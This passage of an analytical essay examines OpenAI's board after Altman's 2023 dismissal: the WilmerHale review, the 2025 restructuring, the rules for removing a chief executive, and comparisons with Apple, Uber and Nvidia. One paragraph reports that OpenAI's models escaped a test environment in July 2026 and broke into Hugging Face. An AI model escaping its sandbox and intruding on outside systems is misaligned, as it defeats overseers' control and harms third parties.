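On Friday 8 March 2024, the board announced the end of the investigation and its own enlargement together. Altman got his seat back, and three other people joined. Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in November, had run the Gates Foundation. Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, added that Desmond-Hellmann had served on Facebook's board, that Simo had once run the Facebook app, and that Seligman had been a lawyer for Bill and Hillary Clinton. (Gerut also has Brockman rejoining the board, but OpenAI's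 announcement lists only Altman.)

These were experienced directors of large organisations, which the old board had lacked. OpenAI described their backgrounds as including technology, nonprofits and board governance. It did not claim that any of them knew much about AI safety, although the old board had been looking for a director who did. McCauley named Altman's slowness over that search as one reason for dismissing him.

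The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It created new committees, including one for OpenAI's mission and strategy. Some of these changes are routine for a company of OpenAI's size, but they match the former directors' complaints fairly closely. A conflicts policy could have settled what Altman had to disclose about the Startup Fund, and a hotline might have let employees who were afraid to approach directors in person raise their concerns. Regardless of its view of the dismissal, the replacement board apparently thought the old arrangements were poor.

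### How the review worked

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose two partners at WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Taylor promised "an effective and timely review". A special committee of the board formally hired the firm on 8 December 2023. The committee was probably just Taylor and Summers, since D'Angelo had signed the dismissal and was an obvious witness.

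The committee asked WilmerHale to review the events surrounding Altman's dismissal as chief executive and his and Brockman's removal from the board. By OpenAI's account, the lawyers examined the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others they found themselves. They finished in three months, after reading more than 30,000 documents and holding dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers.

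WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times on its progress and conclusions. The committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision of 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board did so and expressed full confidence in both men. Finally, the committee published a summary of the findings, so the public has the client's account of what its lawyers concluded.

Taylor called the board's conclusion unanimous. If the three new directors had not yet taken their seats, the voters were Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so D'Angelo, who had backed Altman's dismissal in November, declared full confidence in him in March. The review may have changed his mind about Altman. He may also have thought that, after November, no board could remove Altman without wrecking the company.

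Critics have questioned how much the lawyers were free to investigate. thezvi, a hostile commentator, paraphrased the New Yorker investigation as saying that Altman had got Taylor and Summers to confine the inquiry to narrow claims about possible crimes. This conflicts with the committee's description of a comprehensive review. Both accounts could be partly true if the lawyers collected evidence on many subjects but the committee mainly wanted to know whether any of it was disqualifying.

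Altman also ran the company throughout the review, so employees who spoke to WilmerHale were describing someone who would probably still be their boss afterward. *An OA update*, an online forum discussion of the review, relayed a question from the journalist Eric Newcomer, who found it strange that OpenAI's communications staff were issuing strongly pro-Altman statements during the investigation. An employee with a complaint might reasonably have guessed the outcome from those statements. Putting Altman on leave for three months would have avoided this, but the staff had just forced the board to take him back.

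### What the committee published

OpenAI's summary of the findings takes up only a few paragraphs. Its central finding is that a "breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman" led to the events of 17 November. The decision did not arise, according to WilmerHale, from concerns about any of the following:

- product safety or security
- the pace of development
- OpenAI's finances
- OpenAI's statements to investors, customers or business partners

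WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting "on an abridged timeframe", without notice to important stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. They had believed that dismissing him would ease problems within management, and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and that the board's notice of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". But it also found that Altman's "conduct did not mandate removal".

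OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor as telling reporters on a call that WilmerHale had concluded the old board "acted in good faith", words that do not appear in the published summary. He also said the breakdown in trust involved Brockman as well as Altman, which Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* also reported. The committee mentioned only a breakdown with Altman in the summary.

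In the November notice, the directors said Altman had not been consistently candid with them. If WilmerHale thought they had accurately stated their reasons, then lack of candour was their real concern, and there is no need to look for a secret motive. But this finding is about the directors' honesty and leaves open whether they were right about Altman, which was the question most people wanted the lawyers to answer.

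On the day of the announcement, Gerut pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The public could not tell whether one side had lied, the other had been unreasonably suspicious, or both had behaved badly.

WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted because of concerns about OpenAI's finances. That finding is not an audit of the finances, and it does not settle whether Altman should have told the board more about the Startup Fund. Gerut wrote that the findings laid to rest speculation that Altman had been up to something nefarious. They do make a hidden financial scandal less likely, since a board that knew of one would have taken a serious legal risk by publishing this summary, but they don't rule out smaller failings.

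### Conduct that permits removal and conduct that requires it

Some readers thought the findings vindicated Altman. Peers, in *Altman Is More Powerful Than Ever; Trump's TikTok Reversal*, described "complete exoneration". Gerut thought the review had absolved the board for firing Altman but had also found that the board should not have fired him. Neither conclusion follows from the sentence about Altman's conduct.

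Suppose a charity's treasurer hands in the accounts late three years running. The trustees could reasonably replace him or give him another year. If he had been stealing from the charity, their duty as trustees would require them to remove him. A finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" would clear him of anything as bad as theft, but he might still have handed in the accounts late every year.

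Under WilmerHale's finding, the board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman for his conduct or keep him, so neither the old board's decision to dismiss him nor the replacement board's decision to keep him was improper. The finding would still hold if the old board had been right about every incident it complained of.

The finding that the board acted within its discretion is not very informative about Altman either, because the directors could lawfully have dismissed a chief executive who had done nothing wrong. Both findings could be true if Altman regularly misled his directors about things short of a crime, but they could equally be true if he was merely careless about keeping the board informed, or if the directors had come to dislike him.

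The committee also did not say what standard the lawyers used to decide whether Altman's conduct mandated removal. It could have been the law, ordinary good practice or OpenAI's own mission. Schizer, the expert for Musk's side, called it appropriate to dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, which still leaves the directors a choice.

Toner and McCauley could argue for a stricter standard. They thought that a board can't oversee a chief executive it can't believe, and directors have a duty to oversee him. On that view, persistent dishonesty would require removal even if no single lie was serious. The best reply is that directors can first hire their own staff, talk to executives without him, or make him put his statements in writing, and they have to remove him only if such measures are hopeless. The replacement board's hotline and conflicts policy are similarly mild remedies.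 Whether they were enough depends on how bad the problem was, and the committee published nothing on that.

### The exchange in The Economist

Less than three months later, on 26 May 2024, former directors Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist about how the pursuit of profit shapes the behaviour of AI companies (Anderson, 2024, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). They cited their experience at OpenAI to warn against letting such companies govern themselves. A few days later, Toner gave a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) called her first extensive remarks since the dismissal.

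Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May, ending what Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) called a week of "dueling op-eds". They cited the review to dispute the claim that worries about safety had made it necessary to dismiss Altman. They also wrote that, in six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and collegial with his managers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

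The replacement directors' own experience is evidence, and they had seen far more of Altman during those months than most part-time directors see of a chief executive. But they could judge only what they heard about, so if he had left something out, they might well have kept thinking he was forthcoming.

The invented figures from earlier can be used to estimate how much six months without a discovery should reassure a director. The evasive chief executive withheld five things a year, the forthright one withheld one, and directors had a one-in-five chance of discovering each. Over six months, the evasive one would withhold two more things on average, and there is a 64 per cent chance that both of these extra omissions would stay hidden. A director who initially thought the two types equally likely should therefore still see a 39 per cent chance that her chief executive was evasive after six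 months without a discovery. If daily contact raised the chance of discovering each omission to one in two, the figure would drop to 20 per cent.

The testimony of Taylor and Summers deserves some weight, especially if their contact with Altman was as close as they described. But Altman had just lost his job over his dealings with a board, and lawyers were investigating him for nearly half the period their testimony covers. Almost anybody would have been on his best behaviour. The two men's experience suggests that he could work openly with directors he got on with, but it is weak evidence about how he had treated Toner and McCauley.

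The reply also left much of the original article unanswered. Toner and McCauley argued that a company under commercial pressure can't reliably police itself, which could be true even if Altman had been perfectly candid. Taylor and Summers did point out that OpenAI had held discussions with governments around the world. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accepted this but doubted that they wrote their article in good faith.

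Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of OpenAI, also defended the former directors' motives. He argued that they had never wanted to destroy the company, because when nearly all the staff threatened to leave, they gave up their seats and brought Altman back so that it would survive. This is a good reply to anyone who takes Toner's remark about destroying the company as a plan. It does little to show that the directors were right about Altman, since people acting in good faith can still misjudge a colleague.

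### The missing report

When the review ended, OpenAI published only a summary. A commenter on *An OA update* had estimated an 85 per cent chance that no full report would come out.

In April 2026, the New Yorker investigation found that WilmerHale had produced no written report and had only briefed people orally, according to eDiscovery Today's summary. This seems to contradict OODA Loop, which wrote in 2024 that the lawyers had submitted "their report". Reporters may have assumed that a three-month investigation ended in a document. OpenAI's announcement fits the later account better, because it mentions briefings to the committee but not a written report.

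Ronan Farrow, one of the magazine's two reporters, compared the review with the Enron and WorldCom inquiries on the Decoder podcast (*Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*). Both American companies collapsed after accounting frauds in the early 2000s, and both inquiries ended in long public reports. One of the firms that later merged to form WilmerHale had worked on both inquiries, so WilmerHale's lawyers knew how to write such a report.

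The comparison with Enron and WorldCom is not entirely fair. Both had gone bankrupt, both had thousands of public shareholders, and the government was already prosecuting people. OpenAI was a healthy private company, and private companies rarely publish what their lawyers tell them about their executives. But OpenAI was controlled by a charity with a duty to humanity, and the charity's board had said publicly that it could not rely on the chief executive to be candid. The public therefore had a better claim to an explanation than it would at most private companies.

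Lawyers can have good reasons to report orally. Their advice to a client is normally confidential, but a written report can leak, and an opponent may persuade a court that the client has given up the right to keep it secret. Musk had first sued OpenAI about a week before the review ended, and his lawyers would have wanted to read any written report. Witnesses who had criticised Altman also had reason to prefer that their comments not be written down.

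These reasons are stronger against publishing a report than against writing one. The committee could have restricted a written report to directors, or published a version without names. Doing neither reduced the risk of a leak but made it very hard for anyone to check whether the committee's summary was fair.

Accounts differ on who received the oral briefings. Altman told the magazine he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received them. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage that thezvi quoted. The source is anonymous, and Altman said only that he believed it, so he may have been mistaken rather than lying. Some directors also told the magazine that doubts about the review might lead to "a need for another investigation", as one of them put it. This suggests that the review had not settled the matter even among OpenAI's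 directors two years later.

### How far an outsider can trust the summary

Witnesses at the 2026 trial described under oath many of the events that WilmerHale reviewed, so readers can check some of the published findings against their testimony. News reports of the trial contain no testimony about how WilmerHale did its work.

| Published finding | Later sworn testimony | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
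| The directors did not expect to destabilise OpenAI | Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal | Yes |
| They made no full inquiry and did not hear Altman | Sutskever had not checked several of his claims, and Toner confirmed that Altman could not give his side | Yes |
| Their notice accurately gave their reasons | Toner described a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and candour | Yes |
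| Concerns about product safety did not cause the decision | McCauley agreed that six incidents contributed, and four of them involved safety expertise or safety reviews | Only on a narrow reading |

The summary does quite well on the first three. This is reassuring, because the committee could not have known in March 2024 what these people would say in court. The committee also conceded points that did not help Altman, including that the old board had acted within its discretion and that its notice was accurate. A committee that only wanted to clear him would probably have left those out.

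The finding about safety is accurate only if "product safety" means a belief that a particular model was dangerous. The directors could treat a false claim of legal clearance, such as the one Murati described under oath, as a matter of trust, and WilmerHale apparently did the same. Much of the quarrel was about whether Altman had told the truth about safety reviews, but someone who read the summary in 2024 would probably have assumed that safety had little to do with it.

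The committee also published nothing about the legal advice that trial witnesses later blamed for the dismissal. WilmerHale interviewed the old board's advisers, so it was well placed to judge that advice.

An outsider can therefore be fairly confident about how the directors behaved and why they thought they were acting. The findings are much less useful for judging whether Altman had misled them. For example, one of the most serious charges against Altman depends on whether Jason Kwon had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip its review. WilmerHale could have asked Kwon this in a single interview, and very likely did, but the committee could have published the same summary whichever answer he gave.

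Later directors may not know the answer either. If Altman is wrong about who received the briefings, WilmerHale's findings exist mainly in the lawyers' files and the memories of the people who heard them. Summers left the board in November 2025, after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). If he and Taylor were the only directors who had heard the full briefings, his resignation left Taylor as the only one who could tell the others what the lawyers had said about Altman.

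## The power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive since 2024

In October 2025, OpenAI divided the authority that the nonprofit board had used to dismiss Altman between two boards, both of which Taylor now chairs. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the directors of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and those directors decide who runs it. Altman is the company's chief executive and sits on both boards. If the reported voting rule is right, dismissing him requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's outside directors, whereas in 2023 it required a simple majority of the nonprofit board.

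### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the charity with no say over the chief executive. The business would have become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. The charity would have kept a minority stake and made grants for health care, education and science.

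The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control after all. The two offices then negotiated conditions, and the restructuring closed on 28 October, after both agreed not to object. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original plan, counted 20 concessions. The group thought the result was much better than that plan but a significant downgrade from the charity's former control over management.

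Investors and employees exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares. At closing, the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant, which will give it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its power to choose directors comes from Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds, and doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

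### How a dismissal would work

OpenAI Group's board would ordinarily dismiss the chief executive by a vote. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the directors who are not employees to agree, according to a second-hand account that Shopifreaks published in May 2026, based on court documents and Schizer's analysis of them. OpenAI doesn't mention the rule in its own description of the structure, and neither attorney general listed it among the published conditions.

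OpenAI Group appears to have nine directors, of whom only Altman is an employee. Dismissing him requires two-thirds of the other eight, which means six votes, so three directors can keep him in his job. A simple majority of all nine would have been five votes, so the new rule requires one more, though it also stops Altman from voting on his own dismissal.

The Foundation could get around the two-thirds rule by replacing the directors who vote on the chief executive. Under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. OpenAI adds that the Foundation can replace them "at any time". The agreement does not give the Foundation a direct vote on the chief executive.

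Suppose that six of the Foundation's eleven directors want to dismiss Altman, and that four of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. They would have four of the eight votes there, two short of the two-thirds majority they need. But they could use their majority on the Foundation's board to remove two of Altman's supporters from the company's board. That would leave them with four of six votes, exactly two-thirds. This resembles the two-step process available in 2023.

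The example assumes that the Foundation still decides such matters by simple majority, as the charity did under its 2016 bylaws. It also requires four directors to remove colleagues from one board while still serving with them on the other, which they would do only if they were very unhappy with Altman.

The attorneys general would not necessarily hear about a chief executive's dismissal beforehand. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction of its Class N rights, but not before it removes a director. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists a right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which seems to cover changes to rules rather than personnel. A board could probably still dismiss a chief executive as quickly and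 quietly as in 2023.

The Foundation can lose its power over directors only by giving up its Class N shares, and the California agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's own board. But Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Both attorneys general describe only the appointment of directors as the Foundation's sole power, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described removal that way too.

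Stockholders would find it hard to use their power to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. If each share carries one vote and every share counts, the other stockholders have 74 per cent of the votes, and the holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have to agree. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements. Stockholders could, however, slow a dismissal they saw coming. If six outside directors wanted Altman gone and stockholders removed three of them, the remaining three would have three of the board's five votes, one short of the two-thirds majority they needed. The Foundation could restore that majority by appointing new directors, but Altman would have gained time.

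### The directors in late 2026

OpenAI's list of directors, together with the appointments it has announced since, gives eleven people on the Foundation's board and nine on the company's.

| Director | Background | Joined | OpenAI Group board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Returned March 2024 | Yes |
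| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Before the dismissal | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Chair of the Safety and Security Committee | After March 2024 | Observer, no vote |
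| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor and BlackRock executive | January 2025 | Yes |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2026 | Observer, no vote |

Of the seven directors who served in March 2024, Summers has resigned and Simo no longer appears on OpenAI's list of directors. Only D'Angelo remains of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. Quartz counted him as a director in July 2026, when Vélez and Vince joined the board.

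Most of the newcomers come from finance and government. When Ogunlesi joined, The Verge's *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board* noted that the company was considering a move to for-profit status, and Taylor praised his experience of "complex and dynamic commercial landscapes". According to the OpenAI Foundation, Taylor said Vélez's and Vince's experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

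Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI. According to Toner, he was one of the safety researchers the old board had considered as a director.

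On 9 September, Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI systems may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress so much that people permanently lose control of the result. His subjective estimate of the risk of such a catastrophe was 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

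He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the other directors and the leadership took the problem. He wrote nothing about Altman's conduct or dismissing him. He does have a full vote on the Foundation's board, including on who sits on the company's board.

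His appointment also kept OpenAI's promise to Delaware that, within a year of the restructuring, a second Foundation director, besides Kolter, would stay off the company's board. OpenAI had said that one of the existing directors would "transition" to this role. It appointed someone new instead, so no one had to give up a seat on the company's board.

### Compared with November 2023

| | November 2023 | Late 2026 | Removal is now |
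|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 4 of 6 on the nonprofit board | Reportedly 6 of 8 outside directors of the company, or a Foundation majority that first changes the company's board | Harder |
| Overlap | One board held the power | 9 of 11 Foundation directors also sit on the company's board | Harder |
| Independence | 3 of 6 directors worked at OpenAI | 1 of 11, and 1 of 9 on the company's board | Easier on paper |
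| Information | Directors relied on managers and chance | Formal rights to information, a hotline, a safety committee | Somewhat easier |
| Investors | No vote on directors | Two-thirds of stockholders can remove some directors | Harder |
| Employees' stake | Capped interests in a business valued at $86 billion | Ordinary shares in a much more valuable one | Probably harder |

In 2023, the four directors who wanted Altman out needed all four of their votes. Today the motion would pass even if two of the eight outside directors refused. In the earlier illustration, Altman's lobbying gave each director a 15 per cent chance of changing sides. On that assumption, if exactly six outside directors wanted to dismiss him, the chance that all six would hold firm is about 38 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the four in 2023. If all eight wanted to, the chance that at least six would hold firm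 is about 89 per cent. The new rule is therefore a serious obstacle when the board is divided, but not when nearly everyone has lost confidence in him.

The directors' duties have also changed. In 2023, the directors owed their loyalty to the charity. The company's directors must now normally weigh stockholders' interests too, but on safety and security issues the California agreement requires them to consider only the mission.

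It is unclear whether dismissing a chief executive would fall under this exception. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue. A director who thought Altman had misreported a safety review could argue that only the mission counted. If her complaint concerned his outside investments, she would probably have to consider what his departure would do to the share price. Directors would therefore have a reason to present a future dispute as one about safety.

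On the Foundation's board, the same people owe their duty to the charity and its mission. But the charity is now rich because of its shares, which Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If news of a dismissal cut the share price by a tenth, the Foundation would have about $20 billion less to spend on its charitable work. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar who analysed the old structure, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

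The California agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide the training. This seems a modest remedy, since a director can understand which duty applies and still find it hard to set the other aside.

The board is more independent than it was, but by less than the number of employees on it suggests. Sutskever, an employee, supplied the deciding vote to dismiss Altman and much of the evidence, so a board of outsiders is not always better placed to act. Not For Private Gain also objected that Vélez and Vince run companies that are large customers of OpenAI, and that most directors have business ties to it or interests in the industry. Such ties don't prove that any director would protect Altman, but the company's board decides for itself whether they compromise a director's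 judgment.

Directors have better rights to information than Toner and McCauley had. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he is entitled to whatever its directors receive. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

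Part-time directors would still need someone to use these rights for them. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive of its own. The nonprofit has a committee that can stop the company from releasing a model, yet at the *Musk v. Altman* trial Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

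A security failure in July 2026 also showed that a right to see everything managers send to the board is of little use when managers themselves don't understand what is happening. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI reportedly took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warning signs.

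Employees have more to lose from a fall in OpenAI's value than in 2023, because returns on their shares are no longer capped, but they would find it harder to leave together. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI*, compared with 770 at the time of the staff letter. At the average cost per person that Microsoft estimated in 2023, absorbing 4,500 people would cost about $146 billion. A rival could still hire the few dozen researchers OpenAI most needs, and that might be enough to frighten a board.

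### Signs of the boards' willingness to act

There is no public evidence that either board has disciplined Altman or openly overruled him on a major decision since his return. The Safety and Security Committee has come closest to doing so. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

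Stokel-Walker explained that under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A formal request to delay a model is therefore a check on Altman's authority. But Kolter did not say which models he meant or whether Altman had wanted to release them sooner. If Altman readily agreed, the committee was doing its job without overruling anyone. Delaying a product by a few weeks is also much easier than dismissing the chief executive.

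Altman's outside investments have given the directors a harder test. The replacement board promised to deal with his conflicts of interest, but in April 2026 Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests and his* reported that they had persisted. He had recently asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors. He had also sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which he holds shares. Boards of public companies usually forbid chief executives from holding large outside stakes and pay them in shares, which the board can withhold. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, so the directors lack this milder alternative to dismissing him.

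Mint also reported that some shareholders had privately questioned whether Altman should lead OpenAI through a share offering, and had suggested Taylor as his successor. Taylor replied that he saw every day why Altman was "so uniquely qualified" for the job. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw "little chance of another dramatic termination", though she thought the board might nudge Altman to control his spending. Transformer wrote in 2025 that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. These are outsiders' judgements, and outsiders would see little difference if the board disagreed with him in private.

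### What a share offering would change

OpenAI has taken steps towards selling shares to the public but has not done so. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 the company announced it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator and had not decided on timing. It later postponed its plans. Brockman told a conference that autumn that he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, which cited Reuters.

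An offering would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because it keeps its Class N rights for as long as it holds Class N shares, however small its stake becomes. The Foundation would also have to approve any new class of shares that can vote to elect directors, except for some issues of existing types. Selling new shares equal to a tenth of those outstanding would reduce its stake from 26 per cent to about 24 per cent. The proportion of other holders needed to remove a director over its objection would fall only from about 90 per cent to 87 per cent.

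But the company could rewrite these rights before an offering, with the Foundation's consent. Most of the people deciding whether to consent would also sit on the company's board. California would get 21 days' notice of any material reduction in the Foundation's rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive.

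In the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, a trust chose most of the directors and the founders had no special vote. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a later amendment created a single share that gave the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on everything put to stockholders. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with that arrangement in place. The trust can still appoint and remove four of the seven directors, but the founders' votes now control the election of the other three, as Stokel-Walker noted.

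Nobody outside OpenAI and the regulator can yet tell whether OpenAI's draft contains anything similar for Altman. Investors should be able to check the two-thirds rule when OpenAI publishes a prospectus. Employees would eventually be able to sell shares on the open market instead of depending on a single tender offer, as they did in 2023. They would also see, within minutes of the announcement, how a dismissal had affected their savings.

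## Four readings of what the episode showed

OpenAI's directors may never use their new rules to dismiss Altman, so the five days in November 2023 remain the best evidence on whether a board bound to a mission can remove a powerful chief executive. People have drawn four lessons from them. One is that nonprofit control could not have worked, because staff and investors could leave and the board could not stop them. Another is that the board could have made its power work but used it badly. A third, held by Altman's supporters, is that staff and investors rightly corrected a poor decision. The fourth, held by Toner and McCauley, is that no private board is enough, so governments have to set rules for AI companies.

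A person can hold more than one of these readings. Someone who thinks the directors bungled the dismissal may also want legal regulation from outside the company. But the readings conflict on three matters of fact: whether an explanation would have persuaded the staff, whether Microsoft would have offered them jobs anyway, and whether the charge against Altman was sound.

### Could nonprofit control have worked?

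A board can dismiss its chief executive, but it can't make engineers come to work or stop another company from hiring them. OpenAI's directors had about as much legal protection as a board can have, but they gave in within five days.

Constantz, in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback compares to return of Jobs, Altman*, wrote that the episode showed how employees, investors and commercial partners can put pressure on a board that removes a founder. Natasha Sarin, a law professor at Yale, concluded more broadly in *Why the Nvidia Board Folded* that OpenAI's case and a recent one at the chipmaker Nvidia both show "how little power today's boards have to constrain superstar executives".

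If this is right, employees and investors are the real check on an AI company, and directors can remove a chief executive only when at least one of those groups accepts it. The same groups could also bring a chief executive down. If OpenAI's researchers and Microsoft had lost faith in Altman, he would have been in serious trouble even with a friendly board. This reading therefore implies only that a charity's directors can't control Altman alone.

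The European foundations that Eldar and Orberg list are evidence against a general version of the claim. Nonprofits have controlled Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk for generations. But a brewery keeps its brands and equipment when its managers leave, whereas much of OpenAI's value was in a few hundred people whom Microsoft was willing to hire. The founders of both European companies also died long ago, so their foundations' success is weak evidence about what happens when a board dismisses a popular founder at the height of a boom.

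Sarin's own comparison with Nvidia is a problem for anyone who blames the nonprofit form, because shareholders elect Nvidia's directors, who also took their chief executive back. Looking at companies without the nonprofit form helps show how much it mattered.

### Apple, Uber and Nvidia

Apple had been a public company for five years when its board turned against its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. Коммерсантъ's *Искусство возвращаться* (2026) says the directors decided in 1983 to hire an outside chief executive to make up for Jobs's temper and stubbornness. Jobs chose John Sculley of PepsiCo. Jobs ran the Macintosh division, which made no money, while the older Apple II brought in most of the profit. Jobs and Sculley quarrelled, the board sided with Sculley, and Jobs lost the Macintosh division.

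Jobs left Apple that September. Steve Wozniak, a fellow co-founder, said Jobs had gone voluntarily, while Jobs said he had been fired. He returned when Apple bought his next company, NeXT, more than eleven years later.

Apple's directors had a much easier task than OpenAI's. Jobs was not the chief executive, so they didn't have to find a new one, and the division he ran was not the company's main source of revenue.

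Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017 because major investors demanded it after scandals over the company's workplace culture and business practices, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *From Steve Jobs to Jensen Huang* (2026). Uber had no permanent successor until Dara Khosrowshahi took over in August, but Kalanick never got the job back. OpenAI's largest investor, by contrast, was helping Altman after the board dismissed him.

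Nvidia is the closest match. Jensen Huang co-founded the company, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, and had run it for 33 years. In autumn 2026 newspapers reported that he had had relationships with two women. US officials suspected one, an executive at an Nvidia customer, of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denied. The other reportedly worked under Huang at Nvidia. On 8 November he admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone. The board announced an investigation but expressed confidence in him. Three days later he was no longer running the company.

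Early reports disagreed on whether Huang had resigned or the board had removed him. Entrepreneur Middle East wrote that the board had "ousted" him. Nvidia told the US securities regulator that its directors had accepted his resignation on 11 November, and it gave no reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Harvey Jones, the board's chair, later told investors that Huang had "voluntarily resigned", in a statement quoted in Marketplace's *Why Silicon Valley can’t let go of its superstar CEOs* (2026).

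The news agencies' reporting reconciles these versions. Reuters reported that the board met late on 11 November to decide whether to remove Huang, and Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026) reported that the directors left him no choice but to resign. Nvidia's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove an officer with or without cause, but Outlook India's *What Happened Behind Nvidia's Closed Doors Before Jensen Huang Resigned?* noted that there is no public record of such a vote. Huang therefore formally resigned, but under a threat that the directors had the power to carry out.

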